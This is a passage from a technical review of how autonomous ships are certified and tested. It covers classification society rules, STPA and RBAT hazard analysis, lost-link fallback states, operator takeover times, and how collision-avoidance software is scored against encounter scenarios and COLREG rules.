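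This should work well for conditions the ship can measure, such as visibility. It is less likely to help with an oddly shaped barge on a clear day, because the model may fail to recognise the barge even when every measurement is within range. Since the requirement applies only to high-risk functions, a ship with an officer who continuously watches the software does not need such an envelope.

### ClassNK, Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas

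The Japanese society ClassNK concentrates on how autonomous ships differ from conventional ones. It points out in its 2023 white paper that a crew can keep a ship safe outside its systems' operational design domain, so the ship's operational envelope can be wider than that domain. The difference shrinks as people do less, and disappears when no humans are involved. An owner who removes the crew may therefore have to accept a narrower envelope unless the software improves.

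ClassNK also accepts that some defects will become apparent only in use. It proposes a database of defects and near misses to help developers improve their designs and classification societies revise their rules and assessments. This addresses the limits of testing before approval, but it depends on owners reporting events that could embarrass them.

Lloyd's Register is still developing its approach with industry. In October 2026, it agreed to work with Sagar Defence Engineering on ways to certify autonomous and remotely operated systems (Strong, 2026, *LR and Sagar Defence advance maritime autonomy*). The work covers trials, safety cases and assurance in service. Bureau Veritas' *Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020) provides general guidance for unfamiliar designs. Like DNV's general method, it is not specific to ships that navigate themselves.

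### From approval in principle to class notation

A developer can receive several documents before a ship is in class, and they differ greatly in what they establish. The first is usually an approval in principle, which ABS defines as a statement that a novel concept complies with the intent of its rules, subject to conditions for the final design. The design may still be incomplete at this stage.

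In November 2026, the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced that DNV had given approval in principle to AUTONOMAST, a kit that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. The company called it the first such approval under the AROS rules. *ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that DNV assessed navigation, remote supervision, fallback behaviour and fault handling, and found no significant technical barrier to the design. Ozberk cautions that the approval does not cover every vessel and mission.

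By 2024, ST Engineering had installed the AUTONOMAST kit on vessels ranging from 15-metre craft to roll-on/roll-off ships, which turn and stop very differently. Even type approval, which covers a finished product, would not establish how the kit performs on each vessel. Under UR E22, a type-approved system normally still needs a certificate for the particular ship, because its settings and installation vary from ship to ship.

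A statement of compliance can involve checking a real vessel as well as a design. Offshore Energy's *DNV*, an article on the launch of AROS, reports that the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity was the first to receive one for DNV-CG-0264. It covers a concept for operating the company's Armada 78 survey vessels with remote support, and one of them, *Armada 78 03*, completed the upgrade and verification. The statement concerns compliance with a guideline for one way of operating, and does not show that the vessel could safely sail with nobody on board.

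A class notation appears on a particular vessel's certificate, and the owner must maintain it through surveys. In 2023, ABS gave the ocean drone company Saildrone an approval in principle for its 10-metre *Voyager* and, later that year, a class certificate (ABS, 2023). ABS also classed the company's 20-metre *Surveyor* in August 2025 (ABS, 2025). The *Surveyor*'s notation, quoted by Janes, includes AUTONOMOUS (NAV, MNV, PRP, AUX, RO3). This means that its navigation, manoeuvring, propulsion and auxiliary systems are autonomous, and a remote operator supervises them only as needed.

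ABS rates navigation with this level of supervision as high risk in its matrix, so the notation reflects one of its more demanding assessments. The notation is still limited evidence for larger ships, because a 20-metre drone can do far less damage in a collision than a loaded container ship.

Classification societies leave some matters to governments. ABS leaves the training and qualifications of remote operators to the flag state. DNV states that flag and coastal states hold ultimate responsibility for approval. A ship can therefore have a class notation and still lack permission to operate without a crew.

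### Does case-by-case assessment give consistent results?

Case-by-case assessment, like the Code's open wording, can lead to very different tests for similar ships. Some of the evidence for this comes from DNV employees. Vogler, Sames and colleagues write that case-by-case qualification and broad guidelines have led to inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations and a lot of extra engineering work. They have some reason to emphasise this problem, because they present AROS as helping to solve it. But their criticism also applies to the kind of process DNV itself has used since 2018, which makes it more credible.

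In its position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, IACS describes the lack of specific requirements for the hardware and software of autonomous systems as the main barrier to their development. It argues that without such requirements, classification societies cannot clearly define verification and validation or carry them out properly. IACS is preparing recommendations on risk assessment techniques and on communications, but neither would by itself set a standard for avoiding collisions.

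Jørgensen defends individual assessment, arguing that requirements cannot fully cover so many novel concepts. AROS is a compromise that standardises the categories and the process, and allows developers to reuse systems that DNV has already qualified. That should reduce differences in what societies ask developers to show, but it does less to reduce differences in the evidence they accept. Vogler and colleagues acknowledge that the industry still needs more quantitative performance measures and more standardised tests, so two ships with the same AROS notation could have passed tests of quite different difficulty.

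Classification societies are hard to compare because they use their labels differently. ABS can give the notation AUTONOMOUS to a function in which a person carries out the software's decision. Software that only advises a person can be part of one of DNV's AROS notations, but ABS would label it SMART.

### Societies are paid by those they assess

Owners and shipyards generally choose a society and pay its fees, so a society that demands more tests than its competitors may lose business. The applicant also does much of the work that determines how demanding the assessment will be. ABS suggests that the vessel's operator lead the risk assessment and the choice of risk category, and that ABS verify them. Lloyd's Register and Sagar Defence Engineering plan to work together to help shape future certification requirements. These arrangements give societies a reason to be lenient in borderline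 cases, although they do not show that a society has approved an unsafe ship.

Societies can reply that they need to work closely with developers because developers know the technology best, and that a flaw is much cheaper to fix early in the design. They can also point to their formal independence. Bureau Veritas's general conditions, for example, state that it remains an independent contractor and that its staff do not act as the client's agents. This protects surveyors from having to take instructions from the client, but the society still has an interest in being hired again.

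The flag state can reject a weak assessment, but a small administration that relies on its classification society for technical advice will struggle to notice what the society missed.

An owner cannot escape the common rules in UR E22 by moving to another IACS member, so societies have little room to compete by relaxing those minimum requirements. No equivalent minimum exists for how well software avoids other ships, so an owner could still look for the society with the least demanding requirements. To find out how much this matters, a flag state could have two societies assess the same ship separately and compare the encounters, sea states and pass marks each accepted.

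## Hazard analysis, fallback states and takeover by a human

The MASS Code and the classification societies' rules both base the test plan on a risk assessment. Engineers often look for hazards using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they take the components one by one, write down how each could fail, and trace what the failure would do to the ship. FMEA is good for discovering, for example, that one blown fuse would stop both steering pumps, but it is less good at finding accidents in which nothing breaks, because it starts from a broken part.

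Such accidents happen when parts that work as designed combine badly, or when the design did not account for the situation. IMO calls them systemic failures and expects a risk assessment to cover them. People are often part of the combination. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants supervised simulated uncrewed cargo ships, and the results suggested that human-factor problems could remain even when a system's components are reliable. The Code refers submitters to STPA and RBAT, two methods for identifying how such accidents could happen, but requires neither.

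### STPA and the lost link

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for orders that could be dangerous and then for reasons a person or a program might give them. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Take the 90-metre container ship again, heading north at 12 knots with nobody on board. A coaster, also making 12 knots, approaches at right angles from starboard. Both ships are two nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will reach it together in ten minutes, and the container ship has to give way. At this moment it loses its link to the remote operations centre. (These figures are invented, like the ship.) The analysis has four steps:

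1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or an oil spill, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that causes a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Here it is the ship coming too close to another vessel.
2. They draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The operator ashore commands the navigation software, which commands the rudder and engine. A separate program monitors the link and can order the ship into its fallback state.
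3. For each order, they look for unsafe control actions. An order can be unsafe because it is missing, because the situation makes it dangerous, because its timing or sequence is wrong, or because it ends too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

The table gives some results for the lost link, with the mitigations and tests that follow from them.

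| Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software does not order a turn | It is waiting for the operator's approval, which cannot arrive | Let the software give way without approval when the link is down | Cut the link just before approval, at several distances from the coaster |
| The fallback program orders a stop in the path of another vessel | It checks the link but not the traffic | Choose the fallback according to the traffic | Cut the link with a second vessel following the coaster |
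| The software orders the turn too late | A timer waits 60 seconds before declaring the link lost | Keep avoiding traffic while the timer runs | Vary the outage from a few seconds to many minutes |
| The software ends the turn too soon | The link returns and the ship resumes its old route | Finish the encounter before changing mode | Restore the link halfway through the turn |
| An operator's order takes effect after it has become dangerous | The order was stuck in a queue and arrives when the link returns | Put a time limit on every order | Delay an order and deliver it during the manoeuvre |

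Everything in the table except the link can be working as specified. Analysts doing an FMEA would also include the loss of the link, but they might record the effect as "ship enters fallback state" and treat the problem as solved. With STPA, they also have to consider whether that fallback is safe with a coaster two miles away.

The result still depends on the diagram, and a team that leaves out the 60-second timer is unlikely to test it. STPA also does not rank scenarios by likelihood, so a team can easily end up with more scenarios than it can test and no clear basis for choosing among them.

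### RBAT counts independent safeguards

Analysts can use the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) to rank scenarios. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) contracted DNV to develop it between 2020 and 2024, to help EU administrations analyse and approve preliminary designs. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) groups the method's 19 steps into five parts.

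Analysts first divide the ship's mission into voyage phases, operations and control actions, until each action has one person or program responsible for it. On the container ship, the navigation software might be responsible for choosing an avoiding manoeuvre during the coastal passage. They then apply guidewords similar to STPA's, such as "not provided" and "stops too soon". Eight types of unsafe condition and six types of cause give 48 combinations per function, so analysts merge those with equivalent results.

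For each scenario, the analysts identify the worst credible outcome without any safeguards and rate its severity on a five-level scale, where more than one death is rated catastrophic. They also rate exposure, which is how often the conditions for the accident are present. Exposure to other ships, for example, is high if they are nearby for more than 10% of a voyage phase and low if they are nearby for less than 1%.

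RBAT has analysts count the independent measures that would prevent the accident. It does not require them to estimate how often the software will fail, because such failures are so hard to predict. Fault detection built into the software is rated "moderate" at most. One independent measure raises the rating to "medium", two raise it to "high", and the scale continues up to four measures.

The analysts combine severity, exposure and this rating into a risk level. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Medium risks are common because ships seldom have many independent measures. For medium risks, Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest comparing the event with the same event on a ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. This gives an approver a practical way to apply the Code's benchmark of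 a conventional ship, at least to individual scenarios.

RBAT can also change what people test. A five-knot speed limit might make a collision between two ships survivable, but a ship at that speed could still kill people in a kayak. Radar may also miss the kayak, so fewer safeguards would work. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for kayaks than for ships, even if the autonomous ship meets fewer kayaks. A developer with this result should probably spend less time testing encounters between large ships and more time testing whether cameras can detect kayaks.

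The method depends heavily on the measures being independent. Two measures are not independent if they share a controller, a power supply or a sensor. Even satellite positioning receivers with different designs can fail in the same way if their makers worked from similar requirements.

Kvinnesland and colleagues give an example of a fallback chain with eight responses. The navigation software can steer clear, hold position, or idle the thrusters while it waits for the operator. The operator can set the course and speed, order the ship to hold position, steer it with a joystick, control each thruster separately, or shut the thrusters down. If the software has failed to notice another ship, nothing will trigger most of these responses. RBAT therefore limits the credit for such scenarios to the number of independent ways to detect the danger.

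Losing the link to the operator also reduces the available responses. Five of the eight need the operator, and idling the thrusters only gains time until the operator steps in. An emergency shutdown may still be possible if it has its own communication channel, but it leaves the ship drifting. The two remaining responses, steering clear and holding position, depend on the same navigation software. If a fault in the ship's network cuts the link and also disrupts that software, the ship may have no working response.

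RBAT has weaknesses. Each measure normally raises the rating by one level, whether it works nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000, unless the submitter argues for an exception. Analysts also assess each function on the assumption that related functions work properly. This keeps the analysis manageable, but heavy weather could interrupt the link and hide a small boat among radar echoes at the same time, and the analysis would miss that combination unless someone deliberately added it.

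### Why a ship cannot always just stop

Stopping is often a good response to a lost link if the ship does it early. Suppose the container ship needs four minutes and 0.4 nautical miles to stop from 12 knots, slowing at a steady rate. If it starts slowing four minutes before it would meet the coaster, it will be 0.4 miles short of the coaster's track when the coaster passes. If it starts two minutes before, the gap is 0.1 miles, and with one minute left, the gap is about 45 metres, half the ship's length.

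A stop that avoids one vessel can also put the ship in front of another. Suppose the container ship turns and passes behind the coaster, then stops because the link is still down. If another vessel is following 1.5 miles behind the coaster at 12 knots, it will arrive seven and a half minutes later. In a busy traffic lane, several more may follow.

A ship also steers worse as it slows down. The force on a rudder falls roughly with the square of the speed of the water flowing past it, so halving that speed leaves about a quarter of the force, while the wind and current stay as strong as before. A ship that stops its propeller may swing side-on to the waves and drift. At two knots it would cover a nautical mile in half an hour, which may be harmless far out at sea but not beside a reef.

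There are four main alternatives, and each suits different conditions:

- **Holding position** with thrusters prevents drift but needs power, a reliable position and enough thrust. The force of a 20-metre-per-second wind is nearly 80% greater than that of a wind at the example ship's limit of 15. A ship holding position without an anchor is also still under way in the sense of COLREG, so it may have to move out of another vessel's way.
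- **Slowing down** gives everyone more time and keeps some steering. Other vessels may not notice a small change of speed, however, and the ship may become harder to control in wind.
- **Continuing** keeps full steering and lets the ship finish its avoiding manoeuvre. The drawback is that it sails on without human supervision, and each minute at 12 knots takes it another 0.2 miles.
- **Anchoring** can hold the ship without engine power, but only where the depth and seabed are suitable. The ship has to lose most of its speed first. COLREG also tells vessels to avoid anchoring in traffic separation schemes, where ships follow one-way lanes, as far as practicable.

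If the ship loses its link, the best response is probably to finish giving way, leave the traffic lane, slow down and then hold position in a waiting area, with the anchor ready in case the thrusters fail. The right order of these steps will differ between a harbour and the open sea, so one fallback for the whole voyage is unlikely to be enough.

IMO allows several fallback states and calls for more than one independent state to be available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need. It should be possible to test how the ship enters and leaves each state. The anchor should work remotely or autonomously during a fallback, but only autonomous operation is possible when the communications link is down. Testers should therefore check that the ship can release its anchor when neither the link nor the thrusters are working.

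Under the Code, the ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it may be unable to do so in this case. The concept paper *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes running a copy of the ship's control software ashore, so that operators can follow what the ship is probably doing during a short loss of connection. This would help them catch up afterwards. But the copy would not include the coaster's turn after the link failed, so operators could be confident in a wrong picture of the situation when they reconnect.

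### What the Code expects of the operator

When the link is working, the operator is the last safeguard against a bad decision by the software. Under IMO's Code, operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The override should be simple, independent of the systems it controls and effective immediately. Only one location should have control at any time, and the ship should remain under control during a transfer.

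Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take responsibility. The Code gives no figure for ample time. An engineer can quickly measure whether an override is immediate because that is a property of the equipment, but how much time is ample depends on the person, the display and the encounter.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They also distinguish a backup operator, who follows the situation and decides whether to step in, from a passive one, who waits for the system to request help. When the request arrives, a passive operator has to work out what has been happening.

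### How long people need

Taking over an autonomous ship is roughly comparable to what captains of conventional ships sometimes face when they are called to the bridge with little idea of what has gone wrong. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners, who estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. In the most stressful cases they remembered, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

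Some estimates were much longer than the averages. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was ten minutes, more than the average time available in the most stressful cases.

These are memories from a small sample. They also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would not have to make. But captains usually had an officer to brief them, while an operator taking over from software has to rely on alarms and displays, at least at first. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms.

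*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 gamers and navigators supervised vessels remotely. Each participant first dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the participant, and then with a takeover, in which the participant had to detect the event. The researchers randomly varied five factors, including the time available to act (20 or 60 seconds), the number of vessels to supervise (one or three), and whether participants had a decision support system.

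Performance was worse with less time, with three vessels and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Participants who monitored for 30 minutes instead of five were affected by boredom, but their performance changed little. This result is only mildly reassuring, because a real watch lasts hours and may contain no critical event. The five factors had two settings each, which made 32 combinations, each tested by one participant, so the experiment shows the effect of each factor better than it shows how they combine.

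Now suppose the container ship has a working link and its software asks for help ten minutes before it would meet the coaster. To stop 0.4 miles short of the coaster's track, the ship has to start braking with four minutes to go, which leaves the operator six minutes to understand the situation and decide what to do. An operator who needs three minutes to understand it has three left to decide, and one who needs five has only one.

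A late detection is much worse. If the radar first picks up a stationary fishing boat half a mile ahead, the ship will reach it in two and a half minutes, and the average captain in the survey would still be working out what was happening. An operator who was already watching the cameras could act faster, but one who waits for an alarm is unlikely to be much help.

### One operator, several ships

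Having one operator supervise several ships would save owners money, but it makes all of these times less certain. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects this arrangement on long ocean passages. With mature automation, operators would seldom need to intervene, so they could lose their skills and "ship sense" and be less prepared when they do have to act.

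Participants in the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues performed worse with three vessels, which is a good reason to doubt that a result for one ship holds for three. The experiment does not establish a maximum number of vessels, since a better display or quieter waters could change the result.

An emergency can also take up an operator's full attention, leaving little for watching traffic around a second ship. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson studied an exercise on an uncrewed river ferry that combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to shore. They observed problems with coordination, communication and situational awareness, even though professional rescue services took part.

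In RBAT, a measure that needs continuous human supervision may no longer count if one operator has two ships entering port at the same time. The owner could stagger the arrivals, or design the ships so that operators only need to respond to alarms. The second option avoids the scheduling problem but lowers the effectiveness rating by one level in many scenarios. The Code suggests that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may call for a review of the approval.

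### Does the operator count as an independent layer?

The best argument for counting the operator as a safeguard is that people can notice problems differently from software. An operator who compares the camera picture with the radar and the chart may see a boat that the software has missed, even though no alarm has sounded. People can also deal with events the hazard analysis left out. The captains in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues did not mention fire when asked why officers usually called them to the bridge, but some named it when asked about their most stressful call.

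An operator ashore sees the sea through the ship's sensors and data link. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on technical systems. They cannot feel the ship roll or look past a camera covered in salt. If the same camera feeds both the software and the operator, a dirty lens can cause both to miss a hazard. An operator who relies on the software to raise an alarm provides no independent detection when the software fails.

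Kvinnesland and colleagues sensibly allow an operator to take part in several safeguards, provided each has its own independent means of detection. They count comparing cameras, radar and charts without an alarm only once in a scenario. The ABS matrix gives no such credit to an operator ashore.

The credit given to the operator should therefore depend on the scenario. The operator is a reasonable extra layer of protection when an encounter develops over ten minutes, the link is working, and the operator has a separate source of information and no other ship to watch. If the link is lost, the operator should get no credit until it returns. Where an owner claims the credit, the approver should ask for tests of unannounced takeovers late in a long, quiet watch, and judge the results by the slowest operators as well as the average.

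## Encounter scenarios and how a ship's behaviour is scored

A hazard analysis might call for a test in which the container ship loses its link while a coaster approaches from starboard. Someone must first decide where both ships start, how fast they go, what the coaster does if the container ship fails to turn, and what counts as a good result. In scenario-based testing, developers write many such encounters, run the navigation software through them (mostly in simulation) and score what the ship does. The pass rate therefore depends on the choice of encounters and the scoring method as well as on the software.

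### What a scenario specifies

Every scenario sets a starting position, course and speed for the ship under test, which testers call own ship, and for each of the other vessels, which they call target ships. It also includes the surrounding land, shallow water and traffic lanes, which limit where own ship can turn, so an encounter that is easy in open water may have no good solution in a channel. The remaining elements are conditions such as wind, waves, current, visibility and daylight, and any faults. Faults need exact timing to be testable, so "the link fails" has to become something like "the link fails when the target ship is two miles away and returns 90 seconds later".

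Testers also have to choose how the target ships behave. The easiest target ship to program holds its course and speed whatever happens. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), simulated vessels plan their own avoiding manoeuvres, so own ship meets traffic that responds to it. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, describes a DNV test set-up in which target ships can follow COLREG fully, partly or not at all.

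How the target ship is made to behave affects what a failure means. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) makes the target obey the rules that apply to it, so any violation must come from the software under test. This is a fair way to test rule-following, but real ships sometimes break the rules, and even a stand-on vessel eventually has to act if the other ship does not. An approver should therefore also ask for tests with targets that break the rules.

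### How close and how soon

The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA) summarise most encounters. Both are calculated by assuming that the ships hold their course and speed.

Let r be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. After a time t the target is at r + vt, and the square of the distance between the ships is

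|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

This is smallest when its rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², is zero. Solving for t gives

TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

and DCPA is the length of r + vt at that time. A negative TCPA means that the ships are already moving apart. If they have the same course and speed, v is zero and the distance never changes.

Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots, and the target, 4 nautical miles north and 3 east of it, heads west at the same speed. With the eastward component first, r is (3, 4). The target's velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so v is (−12, −12). Then r·v is −84 and |v|² is 288, so TCPA is 84/288 of an hour, or 17.5 minutes. By then the target has moved 3.5 miles west and own ship 3.5 miles north, which puts the target half a mile west and half a mile north of own ship. DCPA is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71 nautical miles (1,310 metres).

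In this open-water encounter, the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is small enough to involve a risk of collision. The target ship is 37 degrees to the right of own ship's bow, so this is a crossing encounter and own ship must give way. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, the DCPA rises to almost two miles.

Small changes to the starting values greatly affect the outcome. If the target travels at nine knots instead of twelve and neither ship manoeuvres, they collide after 20 minutes.

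Navigation software also uses DCPA and TCPA as triggers. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), for example, takes account of another vessel only when both fall below set limits.

### The 22 Imazu encounters

The best-known set of test encounters comes from a 1987 doctoral thesis on collision avoidance by H. Imazu. According to *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024), own ship meets one target in cases 1 to 4, two targets in cases 5 to 11 and three in cases 12 to 22. The first three cases are a simple head-on encounter, a crossing and an overtaking. In the cases with several targets, all the ships are due to reach the same point at the same time.

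The set became a common benchmark partly because it is small and covers a range of COLREG duties. It also lets developers compare methods, as Waltz and Okhrin (2022) did in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, where they compared their software with two older approaches. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) chose it for *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* because so many researchers already used it.

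However, these comparisons are less direct than they appear, because the same encounter diagram can be a very different test for different ships. Waltz and Okhrin steered a simulated 320-metre tanker through the encounters, while the vessel in *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* was a hydrofoil craft travelling at 25 knots.

Pedersen and colleagues criticise the set for its fixed starting values, since a small change in speed, course or position can completely change what the software does. They also point out that several ships are unlikely to reach the same point at the same time in real life. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) adds that encounters built from the rules, like Imazu's, assume that every vessel obeys those rules, and leave out the weather and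 the features of the waterway.

Both groups built their own scenario sets. Lee and colleagues reconstructed 19 collisions, then swapped the ships' roles to get 30 more scenarios.

| | Imazu | Pedersen and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 22 | 55 | 49 |
| Source | Doctoral thesis, 1987 | Past traffic, interviews with navigators, and analysis of how the rules interact | Collisions in South Korean waters, 2019 to 2023 |
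| Target ships | One to three | One to three | One to four |
| Timing | All ships meet at once | Each target meets own ship at its own time | As in the accident |
| Conditions | None | None, but a companion tool can add shallow water | Recorded wind, waves, current, visibility and fairways |

DNV's set of 55 situations is meant for quick screening. If the software fails any of them, the developer has to correct it and start a new round. A companion program then generates variations.

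The Korean set is closer to what goes wrong at sea. Thirteen of the 19 collisions happened at night. One happened in waves of two to three metres with visibility of one mile, and another in a current of 4.5 knots. But Lee and colleagues left out collisions with fishing boats, pleasure craft and ships at anchor. Leaving out anchored ships could matter. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark with 7,600 test runs in an anchorage task, 1,837 of one learned program's 2,069 collisions involved anchored vessels, although most of the vessels it met were at anchor.

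### Turning the rules into numbers

The crudest score is whether the ships collide. Patil and colleagues also measure the minimum passing distance and how far the ship's speed and heading stray from their intended values. A ship can do well on all of these and still break COLREG, for example by turning to port in a head-on encounter, so testers need a separate score for compliance with the rules.

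This is harder because testers have to put their own numbers on terms such as "ample time". Even the type of encounter depends on a threshold. For head-on encounters, Pedersen and colleagues use a tolerance of five degrees, which users can change, and Lee and colleagues use 11.25. Suppose a ship approaches from 5.5 degrees to the left of own ship's bow, on a course 11 degrees from exactly opposite. With the wider tolerance, the encounter is head-on and own ship should turn to starboard. With the narrower one, it is a crossing in which own ship is the stand-on vessel and should hold its course, so a ship that turns passes one test and fails the other. COLREG gives some help, because a vessel in any doubt should assume that the encounter is head-on.

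Some requirements lose most of their content when converted to numbers. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, express the duty to proceed at a safe speed as a fixed maximum, which their simulated vessel cannot exceed anyway. This maximum does not account for the conditions that officers must consider under COLREG, such as the sea state.

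### One rule in temporal logic

Krasowski and Althoff write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. Müller and colleagues adapt their rule for a give-way vessel in a crossing encounter. With its thresholds filled in and its terms simplified, it reads:

G( crossing lasts 60 s ⟹ F[60, 135 s] (turned 20° to starboard) ∧ F[60, 210 s] (no collision course) )

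G means "always", F means "at some point within this interval", the arrow means "if so, then", and ∧ means "and". Once a crossing encounter has lasted a minute, own ship therefore has 75 seconds to reach a heading at least 20 degrees to the right of its original one, and 150 seconds to get off the collision course.

Müller and colleagues define two ships as being on a collision course if they would pass within 1,800 metres of each other and, at their current relative speed, could cover the distance between them in less than seven minutes. The 1,800 metres comes from giving each ship a circular protected zone with a radius of 900 metres.

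In the worked case, these conditions are first met when the ships are about two miles apart, six and a half minutes before the closest approach. If own ship starts turning one minute later and has turned 30 degrees to starboard after another minute, the predicted passing distance rises from 1,310 to about 1,940 metres. Own ship passes the test because the two zones, each with a radius of 900 metres, require 1,800 metres between the ships. If each radius were 1,000 metres, the required distance would be 2,000 metres and the same manoeuvre would fail.

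The seven-minute limit is just as important, because it lets the software do nothing for the first 11 minutes of the worked case, while the distance shrinks from five miles to two. An examiner who thinks "ample time" means ten minutes before the closest approach would fail a ship that waited that long.

A formal rule can also give good seamanship a failing score. If own ship slowed steadily to six knots over two minutes instead of turning, it would pass about 1.1 miles from the target, outside both zones. It would still fail, because this version of the rule counts only a change of course, although COLREG also allows a change of speed.

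Formulas are still useful despite these problems, but they need to be chosen carefully. An examiner who watches a replay and says "too late" is also applying a threshold, but nobody else can see it or check that it stays the same for the next ship. With a written rule, an approver can repeat the scoring with stricter and looser thresholds and see how much the pass rate changes. If a small change in the required passing distance turns many passes into failures, the software is operating close to the limit.

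### Passing because the rule never applied

A rule of the form "if there is an encounter, then turn" is satisfied whenever there is no encounter, so a high compliance rate can come mostly from runs without one.

Müller and colleagues trained a baseline program on random encounters and tested it on 10,000 more. It complied with the rule in 95.7% of runs, but the rule applied in only 21% of them, and in those the program complied 78.3% of the time. They then tested the baseline on encounters that a search algorithm had built to make other versions of the program fail. When the rule applied in these encounters, the baseline complied only 35.9% of the time.

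Programs trained on such difficult encounters did better. On the random test, they complied about 90% of the time when the rule applied, but they reached their destination in fewer than half the runs, compared with three quarters for the baseline. An approver should ask for all these figures, since a ship could score perfectly on compliance by staying away from traffic and never arriving.

### When the rules conflict

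COLREG describes encounters between two vessels. When a third is present, own ship may have to hold its course for a ship on its port side while turning for another on its starboard side. Krasowski and Althoff note that COLREG does not specify how to resolve this conflict, so they limit their work to two vessels.

DNV's set includes this situation. Pedersen and colleagues classify each pair of ships separately, which gives own ship two duties that it cannot fully meet at once. The tester must then decide which duty matters more, or judge the run on passing distances and on whether own ship made its intentions clear. Rule 2 allows such judgement but doesn't specify how to make it.

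The problem also arises outside artificial tests. In the port collisions that Lee and colleagues reconstructed, own ship often had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. Software that scores perfectly against rules for two-ship encounters may never have been tested in this situation.

### How much of the range a test set covers

Suppose a tester varies six parameters: the target's bearing, distance, course and speed, the wave height and the visibility. With ten values each, there are one million combinations. If each simulated run takes a minute, 1,000 computers would finish them in 17 hours. Adding a second target ship with its own bearing, distance, course and speed raises the number to ten billion, which would take the same computers 19 years.

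Testers therefore run a sample. If they choose 3,000 of the million combinations at random and the ship passes them all, they can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about one in 1,000 combinations. That still allows almost 1,000 failures among the million. If the ship fails in only ten combinations, a sample of this size has a 97% chance of missing all of them.

The result also doesn't cover values between the ones on the list. In the worked case, a target at 12 knots passes 0.71 miles away and a target at nine knots hits own ship, so a coarse list of speeds could easily skip the dangerous one. Failing one in 1,000 combinations is also not the same as failing one in 1,000 encounters at sea, because some combinations are common and others almost never occur. To estimate a failure rate in service, testers have to draw scenarios in proportion to how often the ship will meet them,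 for instance from traffic records, but the sample will then include very few of the rare ones.

Testers can choose scenarios more efficiently. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues, 2022) uses a Sobol sequence, which spreads the points more evenly than random sampling, and groups similar scenarios together. Testers can also ensure that every pair of values occurs at least once, which takes fewer than 200 runs for the six parameters. This would reveal a failure that needs high waves and poor visibility, but could miss one that also needs a slow target. Another option is to use an algorithm to search for failures, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does by varying the target ships' routes.

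Like a list of failures, a list of parameters can leave something out, and none of these methods would reveal the omission.

### From perfect scores to harder tests

An early study shows that a perfect score can mean little. In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) trained a program by trial and error, rewarding it for following its route and penalising it for risk. They concentrated on the rules for head-on and crossing encounters because the rules on safe speed and avoiding action were too hard to quantify. They replaced the rules' wording with a risk index that combined the closest point of approach with the other vessel's distance, bearing and approach speed. They took the initial weights from earlier research and adjusted them until the ship behaved as they wanted.

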